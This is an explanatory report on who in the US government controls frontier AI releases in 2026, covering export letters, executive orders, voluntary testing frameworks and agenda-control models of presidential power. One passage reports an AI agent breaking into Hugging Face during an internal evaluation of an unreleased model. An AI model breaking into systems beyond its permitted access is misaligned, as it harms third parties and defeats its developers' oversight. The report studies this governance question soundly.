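# Who in government controls the release and safety of frontier AI models when authority is divided

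## Who decides when a frontier AI model is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one as better models appear. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the other American developers of frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese developers.

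Until 2026, developers of frontier AI models chose release dates much as other software companies do. In April of that year, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps people who attack computer networks as much as those who repair them. By late June, both OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting new models at the request or order of the federal government, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

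### From training to withdrawal

A developer decides at several points whether to proceed with a frontier AI model. The first decision is whether to train it, which ties up a large stock of computing hardware for weeks or months. Once the model exists, the company decides how its own staff may use it. The company may then give access to trusted partners, which are organisations that can use the model before, or instead of, the general public. General release follows, when any customer can use the model. A model can also be withdrawn after release.

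Anthropic announced decisions at three of these points on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed early training of its next model from November to January, would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones, and had paused the general release of new advanced models. He described the training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

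A frontier model can cause harm before its release, while the company is using it internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The break-in began during an internal evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A government that could act only at general release could not have intervened.

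Federal officials have intervened most forcefully in the withdrawal of models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by removing both for all users, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A company can withdraw a model this way only while the model runs on computers the company controls and customers reach it over the internet. If a developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters it acquires in training, anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere. General release is then close to final, because no later order will recover the copies.

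### Whether, to whom and on what conditions

At any of these points, a government might try to decide whether the model may be released at all, who may have it, or which tests, safeguards and reports to require from the developer. These decisions require different powers, and an official who holds one may lack the others.

At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 only to a small group of trusted partners. Accounts differ on how much the government decided. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not necessarily mean that the government had to approve each one. But OpenAI also objected to "this kind of government access process" becoming the long-term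 default, which suggests that officials did more than receive a list of names.

A testing requirement can become a veto on release, although such conditions look milder because a developer that meets them keeps control of the launch. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Their bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to examine a model before its initial release. The developer could then generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill also permits deployment if the government fails to finish its review in time, which would return the decision to the developer.

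### The developer as default decision-maker

No federal statute requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. By October 2026, Congress had passed no law that broadly regulates the development or use of AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. In early December, a power designed specifically to block dangerous models still existed only in proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a full licensing regime that requires approval before release.

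If the government does nothing, a developer can release an AI model, whereas a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Tech Policy Press reported that some administration officials likened their planned oversight of AI to an "FDA for AI". But President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a voluntary testing framework, disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

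A developer does not need a federal permit to release a frontier AI model, and no federal official has a general right to be consulted first. The burden therefore falls on any official who wants to stop a release, who has to find a legal power that applies, use it in time, and perhaps defend it in court. Developers are still subject to laws that apply beyond AI, such as export controls and the criminal law on hacking.

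Some critics think this description is already out of date. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration runs a de facto licensing system, because other developers saw what happened to Anthropic in June and now act as if they need its approval. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly only after the administration had given what Axios called a green light. The argument may well be correct about effective control, the ability to determine what happens with or without the legal right to decide it. The developer still has that legal right, which is formal authority.

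Developers sometimes use that right to hold a model back. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its own researchers had voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei wants developers to have less discretion, with mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license.

### The actors in government

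The United States separates powers among the president, Congress and the courts, which hold office independently and can check one another. The president directs the executive departments, and White House staff, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, coordinate their work. In October 2026 Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" to this staff and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it.

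Four departments matter most. Commerce administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and houses CAISSI, the centre that tests advanced models. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, contains the NSA, whose director decides which models count as especially capable in cyber operations under Trump's June order. Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, protects civilian government networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. Treasury leads the formation of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and shares in designing the testing framework, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

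The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and can take a company to court for deceiving its customers. Congress writes the statutes, funds the agencies and can summon officials and executives to testify. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, so Trump will face divided government from January 2027. Federal courts can strike down an action that lacks a legal basis, or suspend it with a preliminary injunction while the lawsuit continues, but only after someone sues. States can pass their own laws, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier models.

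### Statutes, regulations, orders and promises

How long a government decision lasts depends heavily on the legal form that its makers give it.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or with two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Congress, by a new statute; the courts, if the statute violates the Constitution |
| Regulation | A federal agency, using a power that a statute gives it | The agency, by a new regulation; Congress, by statute; the courts, if the agency exceeded its power |
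| Executive order | The president | The same president or any successor, by a new order; the courts, if the order lacks a legal basis; Congress, where the order rests on a statutory power |
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often after talks with officials | The company |

A statute is the hardest of these to obtain and to remove. Regulations bind companies just as firmly while they last, but a new administration can reverse them without a vote in Congress. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, would have created an export-control category for model weights, but Trump's appointees at BIS rescinded it in May 2025. That category did not exist when Commerce wanted to restrict Anthropic's models thirteen months later. The Harvard Law Review essay treats its absence as one reason the department had to rely on a less natural legal theory.

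Regulations can also let officials impose a requirement on a single company. The June letter to Anthropic imposed what BIS calls an "is informed" requirement, in which the bureau notifies a company, in writing and confidentially, that it now needs a licence for specified exports. BIS does not have to show outsiders a draft or wait for their comments, so it can issue such a letter far more quickly than an ordinary regulation.

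An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to his own officials. It can tell the commerce secretary how to use powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot create new ones. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing in June 2026 without invoking an existing statute, which he did not do, or getting a new one from Congress. It predicts that courts would have blocked the attempt at once. That prediction is untested, but the principle behind it is widely accepted. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida relied on it when Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. "An executive order can't block states," he argued, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues reported in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trump's order directed federal agencies to challenge those laws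 and to consider withholding grants, which agencies may already have the power to do.

Officials can obtain voluntary commitments quickly because they need no legal power to do so. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month, and said that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In most circumstances, a company that missed these dates would break no law, although the FTC has treated broken public promises in other fields, such as privacy, as deception. Companies may still comply because they want the government's goodwill or protection from rivals, or because they fear what officials could do with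 their other powers.

### Biden's 2023 order and its revocation

Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, shows what an order can do when a statute supports it and how easily a successor can revoke it. Its main demand on developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defence. Companies that trained models with more than a set amount of computation, provisionally 10^26 operations, had to report the training to the federal government, along with the results of their safety tests and their measures to protect the model weights.

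Biden required developers to report to the government, but they did not have to wait for an answer before going ahead. They still decided whether to release a model and to whom.

Trump had campaigned on repealing the order. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, he revoked it, along with other Biden orders, through Executive Order 14148. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress never voted to create or end it, and the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to impose it, did not change. The Congressional Research Service found in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order he had revoked, but that the emphasis has moved from safety, meaning how models themselves behave, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

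The summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much these actors differ in speed. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June, and the models went offline. A company called Legion Legaltech had sued by 23 June. On 26 June the administration let Mythos 5 return to a small group of users. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July that would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, and in late November it was still in committee. However, a court or a new Congress could still undo what a department did in a day. The main questions about each actor are therefore whether it can change a release decision, how fast it can do so, and who can reverse the change.

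## What agenda control means and how an executive can use it

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals others must respond to, and when. A committee chair in Congress has some of this power because she chooses which bills her committee votes on. The Commerce Department had more of it in June 2026, because legislators, judges and customers could only react after its letter led Anthropic to take two models offline.

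Political scientists developed models of agenda control to study school budgets, committees and presidential vetoes. An analyst can use these models to work out how much an official gains by moving first and how much other people's likely reactions limit that gain.

### Vetoes, gatekeeping and persuasion

An official with agenda control can put an option before others, while an official with a veto can only reject an option someone else has proposed. The president can stop an AI licensing bill by vetoing it, but he cannot use the veto to replace the bill with a version he prefers. Gatekeeping means refusing to let a proposal come to a decision. It preserves the status quo, the policy that stays in force unless someone changes it. If a committee chair never schedules a vote on the licensing bill, developers can keep releasing models without a licence, and no legislator has to vote against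 licensing in public.

Persuasion changes what people are willing to do without changing their options. Richard Neustadt, whose *Presidential Power* (1960) shaped the study of the presidency for decades, thought presidents had little else to rely on. According to Howell's summary in *Power without Persuasion* (2003), Neustadt held that a president has few formal powers and succeeds by convincing legislators and officials that his interests are also theirs. Neustadt called the use of formal powers a "painful last resort". Howell objects that personal skill cannot explain why the presidency became steadily more powerful over a century, since recent presidents did not have stronger personalities than Jackson or Lincoln.

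Events in 2026 fit both men's accounts. In September, six companies signed Trump's accord and made promises that no law required, much as Neustadt would have expected. Anthropic, however, received a direction it had not agreed to.

### A proposal that voters must take or leave

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out the standard model of agenda control, based on local budget referendums. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The official wants to spend as much as possible. Only the official can put a budget on the ballot, so residents cannot hold out for the one they would like best.

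Suppose policies lie on a line and everyone prefers a policy closer to their own ideal. The status quo is 0, the voter who decides the result has an ideal of 4, and the proposer has an ideal of 10. The voter compares each proposal with the status quo, which is 4 steps from her ideal. She would accept a proposal at 7, which is only 3 steps away. A proposal at 8 is as far away as the status quo. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so the proposer asks for 8 and gets it. The result is twice what the voter wanted, although she knew everything relevant and nobody forced her to agree.

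The proposer's gain depends on how bad the status quo is for the voter. If the status quo were 2, she would accept nothing above 6. If it were 4, she would already have what she wanted and would refuse any change. Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general version of this result and conclude that residents may actually be better off if the official can impose some tax without their approval, because the fallback is then less bad and he cannot threaten them with it. In Oregon, a school district's fallback came from a base related to its 1916 spending, increased by 6 per cent a year. The base varied widely, so two districts with the same needs could be in very different bargaining positions.

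The proposer in this model can make a proposal and faces no competing ones. If residents could amend the budget, someone would propose 4 and the proposer's advantage would disappear. A president who sends a draft AI bill to Congress has only the right to propose, because members can rewrite the draft or ignore it.

Rosenthal (2012) points out in *The Setter Model* that nobody can predict the effect of agenda control without specifying what the proposer and voters want, which rules apply, what everyone knows, and whether voters look ahead. The 1978 model also allows only one vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the proposer make a series of proposals, each adapted to what has already passed. She always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the starting policy, even though voters look ahead and she cannot commit to future proposals.

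This result requires a condition on preferences that holds when policies can vary in enough ways. The example above does not meet that condition, because once policy reached 4, the deciding voter would refuse every further move. AI policy has more dimensions. A testing rule can vary in which models it covers, who tests them, how long the test takes and which companies are exempt, and someone who controls the agenda can trade these off against one another to find new majorities.

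### When Congress proposes and the president can refuse

In ordinary American lawmaking, Congress proposes a bill and the president accepts or vetoes it. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains whose agreement Congress needs to change policy. If legislators are lined up by their policy preferences, a simple majority needs the median member, the one in the middle. In the Senate, however, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A pivot is the legislator whose vote completes the required number, so the override pivot is the one who decides whether Congress overrides a veto.

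When the status quo lies between the pivots, any change makes at least one of them worse off, so nothing passes. A majority in favour of mandatory testing may therefore fail to get it. Howell finds the president's role in such models of lawmaking remarkably weak for a modern presidency, because he only raises the number of senators a bill needs from 60 to 67.

Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) adds uncertainty about what the president will accept. If Congress always knew, it would have little reason to send him a bill he would veto, except to embarrass him. Suppose the status quo is 0, Congress cannot override a veto, and the president's ideal is 3. He will accept any bill up to 6, so a Congress that wants strict regulation offers 6. If he vetoes it, Congress may conclude that his ideal is 2 and that he will accept nothing above 4. It then offers 4, which is much closer to his actual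 ideal. A president can gain from a veto by appearing harder to satisfy than he is, provided Congress is unsure what he will accept and is willing to try again.

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) extends the analysis to any political system. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The more veto players a country has, and the further apart their preferences are, the fewer changes all of them will accept. Tsebelis adds that legislators who cannot agree on new laws also cannot easily overrule an agency or a court that reads an old law in a way they dislike. The right to propose laws also matters, and political systems assign it differently. In the European Union, the Commission normally has the sole right to propose legislation, a power no American president has.

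### When the president acts first

Unilateral action is a change of policy that the executive makes without a new statute. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, argue that such action gives presidents a form of agenda control that earlier scholars had mostly missed. A president who proposes a bill needs Congress to complete every step required to pass it, but a policy change he makes himself stands unless Congress completes those same steps to reverse it.

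Reversing a president's order is hard because a bill has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers, and the president needs to stop it at only one of these points. If it reaches him, he can veto it and keep his policy with the support of one-third of one chamber. According to Moe and Howell, Congress has overridden only about 7 per cent of vetoes. Legislators also have weak reasons to defend Congress as an institution. Each depends on voters in one state or district, so a member who likes the content of an order will usually support it even if the president bypassed Congress. The president, by contrast, gains personally from any increase in the power of his office.

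The president's legal authority is often vague, which helps him. The Constitution does not mention executive orders. It gives him "the executive power" and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but does not define either phrase. Congress also delegates power to the president and agencies by statute. Moe and Howell expect Congress to delegate broadly where a policy needs speed, secrecy or expertise, and where members would rather leave a divisive choice to others. They think these conditions are more common in foreign than in domestic policy. Export controls and cyber operations meet most of them.

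#### A worked example

*Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action* (Foster, 2019) describes Howell's formal model as Krehbiel's with the president moving first. A simple version shows the advantage of moving first. On a scale where 0 is no federal review of frontier models and 10 is a licence for every release, the status quo is 0, the president's ideal is 3, the override pivot's is 5 and the congressional median's is 8. These numbers are invented.

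If the president does nothing, Congress passes a law at 8. The president vetoes it because the status quo, at 0, is closer to his ideal. But the override pivot is 5 steps from the status quo and only 3 from the law, so she votes to override, and the law takes effect 5 steps from the president's ideal.

Now suppose he first issues an order at 3, his ideal. The override pivot compares any new law with 3 instead of 0. The order is 2 steps from her ideal of 5, so she will accept a law as high as 7, and Congress passes 7 over the president's veto. If he instead issues an order at 5, the pivot has exactly what she wants. A majority of members would like stricter rules, but Congress cannot assemble two-thirds for any other policy, so the order survives.

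| President's order | Law that Congress passes over his veto | Final policy | Steps from the president's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | None | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | None | 6 | 3 |

For an order at any point *x* from 2 to just below 5, Congress responds with a law at 10 − *x*. The president therefore does best by ordering more regulation than he wants. He accepts a policy 2 steps from his ideal because his preferred order would lead to a law 4 steps away. Moe and Howell reach the same general conclusion from their own diagram, in which the president can move policy only as far as the override pivot.

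The pivot's position therefore matters more than the median's. If her ideal were 3 or lower, the president could order exactly what he wanted and the order would stand, even with the median still at 8. A president whose loyal party holds more than a third of one chamber is often close to having this freedom, though how close depends on the seat counts.

Courts can also change the result. Suppose they will strike down any order above 4 because existing statutes support nothing stricter. The president can no longer reach 5, so he issues an order at 4, and Congress replaces it with a law at 6. The limit hurts the president, helps the congressional majority, and leads to stricter regulation even though it reduces the president's power to regulate.

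#### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that everyone knows everyone else's ideal policy, that AI policy can be placed on a single line, and that an order takes effect exactly as written. It also treats Congress as a single chamber that can pass a law without effort. Moe and Howell warn that models of this kind overstate what Congress can do, because they omit the work of building a coalition among hundreds of members with other priorities. If the example included that work, an order at 3 might survive simply because Congress never got around to passing a law at 7.

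It also leaves out the Senate filibuster, which makes little difference here. The president would veto every law in the table, so each needs 67 votes if all senators vote, and a bill with that much support already has the 60 votes needed to end debate. The filibuster would matter if the president and a majority in Congress both wanted a new law, for instance to turn his order into a statute, because 41 senators could then block it.

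Foster raises the more basic question of why Congress did not legislate first. In the example, Congress could have passed 8 before the president acted. He could not then have moved policy back to 5, because a statute prevails over an order that conflicts with it. Howell traces this rule to *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 Supreme Court case. Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams had also ordered it to seize ships coming from them. A captain who followed the order had to pay damages to the owner of a Danish ship he had seized. The president's advantage therefore depends on Congress having left something unsettled by statute, as it has with frontier models.

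### The evidence on presidential orders

Howell counts 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, roughly 130 a year. Many dealt with government staff or public land. On average, 32 a year concerned foreign affairs, 16 the regulation of the domestic economy and 8 social welfare. Presidents used several of the best-known orders to do what Congress would not. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by order after attempts to legislate had failed three years in a row, and paid for it from discretionary funds. Harry Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948, when there was no chance of a statute, though full integration took decades.

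Reversals were rare in the cases he describes. The courts overturned none of the orders Franklin Roosevelt used to take over aircraft plants, shipbuilders and coal companies during the Second World War. Republicans in Congress denounced many of Bill Clinton's orders, but Congress and the courts overturned few of them.

A low rate of reversal is weaker evidence of presidential power than it looks. In the worked example, Congress never reverses the order at 5, but the president chose 5 over 3 only because of how Congress would have responded to 3. A president whose orders all survive may be doing as he likes, or he may be avoiding orders that Congress would reverse.

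Chiou and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Elusive Search for Presidential Power*, tried to tell these possibilities apart by testing three models of how presidents decide on orders against data from 1947 to 2002. In the first model, presidents do not defer to Congress. In the second, they defer to the median member of the chamber, and in the third, to the median member of its majority party. Testing the models required separating important orders from trivial ones, so Chiou and Rothenberg used an item-response model, a technique that educational researchers use to estimate a student's ability from answers to many questions.

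Of the three models compared, the one with deference to the majority party fitted the data best. Chiou and Rothenberg conclude that unilateral action is not the same as presidential power, and that congressional parties, or judges who enforce those parties' wishes, limit what presidents do. All three models may be wrong, but the result counts against the view that presidents who act alone can ignore Congress.

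A party that cannot override a president's veto may still be able to restrain him by means that do not require a statute, which Chiou and Rothenberg emphasise in their later book, *The Enigma of Presidential Power*. Familiar examples are hearings and delays to his nominees. The worked example does not include such means, since only a law or a court ruling can threaten an order in it.

#### Public opinion as a restraint

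Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner agree that Congress and the courts rarely reverse presidents, but argue that public opinion does much to constrain them. *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?* (Christenson and Kriner, 2019) tests whether past approval ratings help predict later executive orders, beyond what earlier orders already predict. It finds that presidents issued more major orders as their approval rose and fewer when it was low, contrary to some scholars' view that presidents turn to orders as a last resort, when they are too weak to get anything from Congress. This does not prove that higher approval leads to more orders, because something else, such as a crisis, could raise both.

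In *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, Christenson and Kriner (2017) ran five experiments within nationally representative surveys to test whether Americans judge unilateral action by constitutional principle, party or policy. Christenson and Kriner (2016) summarised the results, reporting that party and policy mattered far more than constitutional principle and that it made little difference whether a president acted alone or through legislation. People who like a policy therefore do not seem to mind much how the president adopted it.

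Members of Congress who lack the votes to reverse an order can nevertheless reduce public support for it. In five further experiments, described in Boston University's *Profs Kriner & Christenson on Unilateral Action in AJPS*, support for unilateral action fell when Congress raised either constitutional or policy objections.

If this is right, voters do a poor job of protecting the separation of powers. They would hold back a president who restricts an AI model they value, but might well applaud a legally doubtful restriction on one they fear. They may also have less influence over a president who cannot run again, although he still needs allies in Congress who face elections.

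#### Counting more than orders

Scholars disagree about how often presidents act alone, partly because they count different things. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023), the political scientist Jon Rogowski counts other tools as well as executive orders and reports that presidents act alone quite often, especially under divided government. The other guest, Christenson, replies that significant actions are scarce because presidents worry that Congress and the courts could turn the public against them. They could both be right if most unilateral actions are minor.

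Trump issued 292 executive orders between 20 January 2025 and 22 October 2026, according to *Executive (Dis)Order*, a count by the advocacy group States United. That is about 165 a year, and the total is higher than either Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's over two full terms. Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress throughout this period, so his second term does not fit the idea that presidents act alone mainly when Congress is hostile. The count does not separate important orders from minor ones.

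Any count of executive orders would also leave out the action that affected a frontier developer most, Commerce's confidential letter to Anthropic. The statistical findings on orders therefore apply to such letters only by analogy. A president may act more boldly through letters the public cannot read, or officials may send them without much attention from him.

### Does the executive control frontier AI?

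The theory of unilateral action suggests an argument that the executive controls frontier AI in the United States. It has four premises:

1. The executive can act first.
2. Its act binds developers.
3. Congress cannot readily reverse the act.
4. Courts act too late to make a difference.

If all four are true, the executive can in practice decide whether a developer releases a model, but it would still have more control over stopping releases than over safety. An official can keep a model off the market with a letter, but the letter does not make the model safer or reveal what is wrong with it. The president also might not get the policy he likes best. In the worked example, he acts first and Congress cannot reverse him, yet he settles for 5. The argument also assumes that the executive is a single actor, although agencies draft many of the orders that presidents sign.

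#### Acting first

The executive can act before Congress or a court does. Moe and Howell attribute this to the nature of the job, since the president runs the government from day to day, has far more staff and information than legislators, and can act without notice.

But developers move before the executive, and they learn what a model can do before any official does. Presidents therefore have an information advantage over Congress but a disadvantage when they deal with developers. The executive still moves first within government, though it often has to react to a decision that a company has already made.

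#### Binding developers

The second premise is the weakest of the four. Howell notes that the Constitution gives the president clear authority over federal officials but not over private parties. Presidents have still used orders to affect private parties, for example by freezing financial assets and setting terms for government contractors. To bind a company that has no government contract, the president normally needs a statute that covers what the company is doing.

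Biden's reporting rule rested on such a statute. Commerce's letter to Anthropic rested on a less suitable one, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 is voluntary for developers. The premise therefore holds for only some of these acts, and no statute clearly covers a release only to American customers.

A defender of the argument could reply, as the Center for American Progress does, that developers now comply anyway. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on a company's judgement about what officials might do next instead of on a legal duty. A company can revise that judgement if a court narrows the officials' powers or if a rival ignores a request and faces no consequences.

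#### Surviving Congress

The theory supports the third premise best, since a president who opposes a reversal needs only a third of one chamber to block it. The main exception is unilateral action that needs funding. Moe and Howell explain that the president must then get Congress to pass an appropriation, not just stop it from acting. They do not think this cripples presidents, who can often draw on existing funds or include a request in a large spending bill. But it affects some AI policies much more than others. A letter that bars access to a model costs almost nothing, while a programme to test every frontier model needs money for specialists and computing power every year. Congress therefore has more control over whether the government can examine models than over whether it can block them.

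If Chiou and Rothenberg's result still holds, the change of majority in January 2027 will constrain Trump even without enough Democratic votes to override a veto. He would issue fewer major orders that the new majority party strongly dislikes.

#### Waiting for the courts

Moe and Howell expect judges to uphold presidents most of the time, because presidents appoint them and courts depend on the executive to enforce their rulings. They still consider the Supreme Court a greater threat to unilateral action than Congress, because nine justices can act together far more easily than 535 legislators.

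Courts vary widely in how quickly they rule on executive action. In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than two months to reject Truman's seizure of steel mills. George W. Bush created military tribunals by order in November 2001, and the Court did not rule them unlawful until *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* in June 2006. A preliminary injunction can bring relief much sooner, but a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate instead.

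Delay harms a frontier developer more than it harms most litigants. A steel mill is worth about as much after a year in court as before, but competitors may overtake a frontier model that stays off the market that long. The executive can therefore lose the case and still have controlled the release during the only months when it mattered.

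## Formal authority and effective control in the voluntary testing framework

Executive Order 14409 gives no official the right to stop a release, yet OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when the Trump administration asked it to. OpenAI kept the legal right to decide (formal authority), but the government may have gained the ability to determine what happened (effective control). Officials can gain effective control by learning enough about a model to judge it themselves, or by being able to hurt a company that refuses a request.

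### Control through knowledge

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) how a subordinate can determine a decision that belongs to his superior. They call this effective control "real authority". In their model, the superior has the right to choose a project, and the subordinate can only recommend one. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some would be disastrous, so both prefer doing nothing to choosing blindly. Both can then investigate. If the superior learns what each project would bring, she chooses the one she likes best. If only the subordinate learns this, he recommends the one he likes best, and she accepts it as long as their interests overlap enough to make it better for her than no project.

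Suppose, using invented numbers, that the superior has a 20 per cent chance of learning the facts and the subordinate, who is closer to the work, has an 80 per cent chance. The superior makes the decision herself in 20 per cent of cases. In 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), he knows the facts and she does not, so she approves his recommendation. In the remaining 16 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. He therefore decides more than three times as often as she does, even though she has all the formal authority.

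A frontier developer knows more about its model than officials do, and it also has the right to decide whether to release it. If knowledge were all that mattered, officials would have little influence over releases, and a licensing law might change less than its supporters expect. An agency that could refuse a release but could not evaluate the model would have to follow the developer's recommendation or, if it distrusted the developer, refuse without knowing whether the model was dangerous. Early access to models gives officials a chance to form their own view.

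Officials relied heavily on OpenAI when they reviewed GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had also chosen when to show officials what the model could do. The NSA, however, presumably knows more than any developer about foreign hackers and which weaknesses in American networks matter most.

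Aghion and Tirole also identify a drawback of close supervision. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him investigates less, because he gains less from it. By analogy, developers who expect officials to restrict any model that looks dangerous have a reason to test for fewer dangers, or to volunteer less of what they find. A voluntary framework depends on developers to look for dangers and report them.

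### Control through other powers

Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out threats. The federal government buys AI services, investigates companies and controls exports. Congress did not create these powers to control AI releases, but the government can use any of them against a developer that displeases it. An official may not need to mention them, because every developer knows they exist.

The government used the first power against Anthropic early in 2026, after the company and the Pentagon could not agree on how the department might use Anthropic's models in classified settings. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and other developers signed new deals, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Commerce used the export power in June, when its letter took Fable 5 offline two weeks before OpenAI launched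 GPT-5.6.

The FTC began investigating several leading AI companies later in the year. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the commission will compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Members of the Force have met developers to discuss how they will carry out the September accord.

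The government also depends on developers, and an administration that drives one out of the market loses a supplier it wants. Executive Order 14409 tells Homeland Security to help federal agencies, local governments and small operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get access to covered frontier models for cyber defence.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create a benchmark and a framework. Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly lead the work.

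The classified benchmark measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials use it to set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed that threshold and therefore count as covered frontier models. He must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency. The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

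The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that this arrangement puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian standards body, in charge of assessing commercial products. The firm also warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a threshold they cannot read. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners.

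The 30 days in the order come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is the first of these partners. The order sets no period between the partners' access and general release. It also does not require officials to reach a verdict when their access ends, or specify what happens if they find something alarming. If the developer and the government disagree about a partner, the order gives neither the final decision. The developer would normally prevail, because it owns the model and has no duty to take part.

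Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it does not forbid them to restrict a model under another law. Section 5 preserves the authority that statutes already give the agencies, and it gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. The Center for American Progress calls the June action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the order. The action did contradict the order's spirit, but Commerce was using a different legal power, which section 3(c) does not mention.

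The government already had some early access to models before Trump signed the order. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May that the Commerce centre had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to test their models before release. The order added a classified threshold and a role for the NSA, and for the first time gave the government a part in choosing a developer's early customers.

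### The request to limit GPT-5.6

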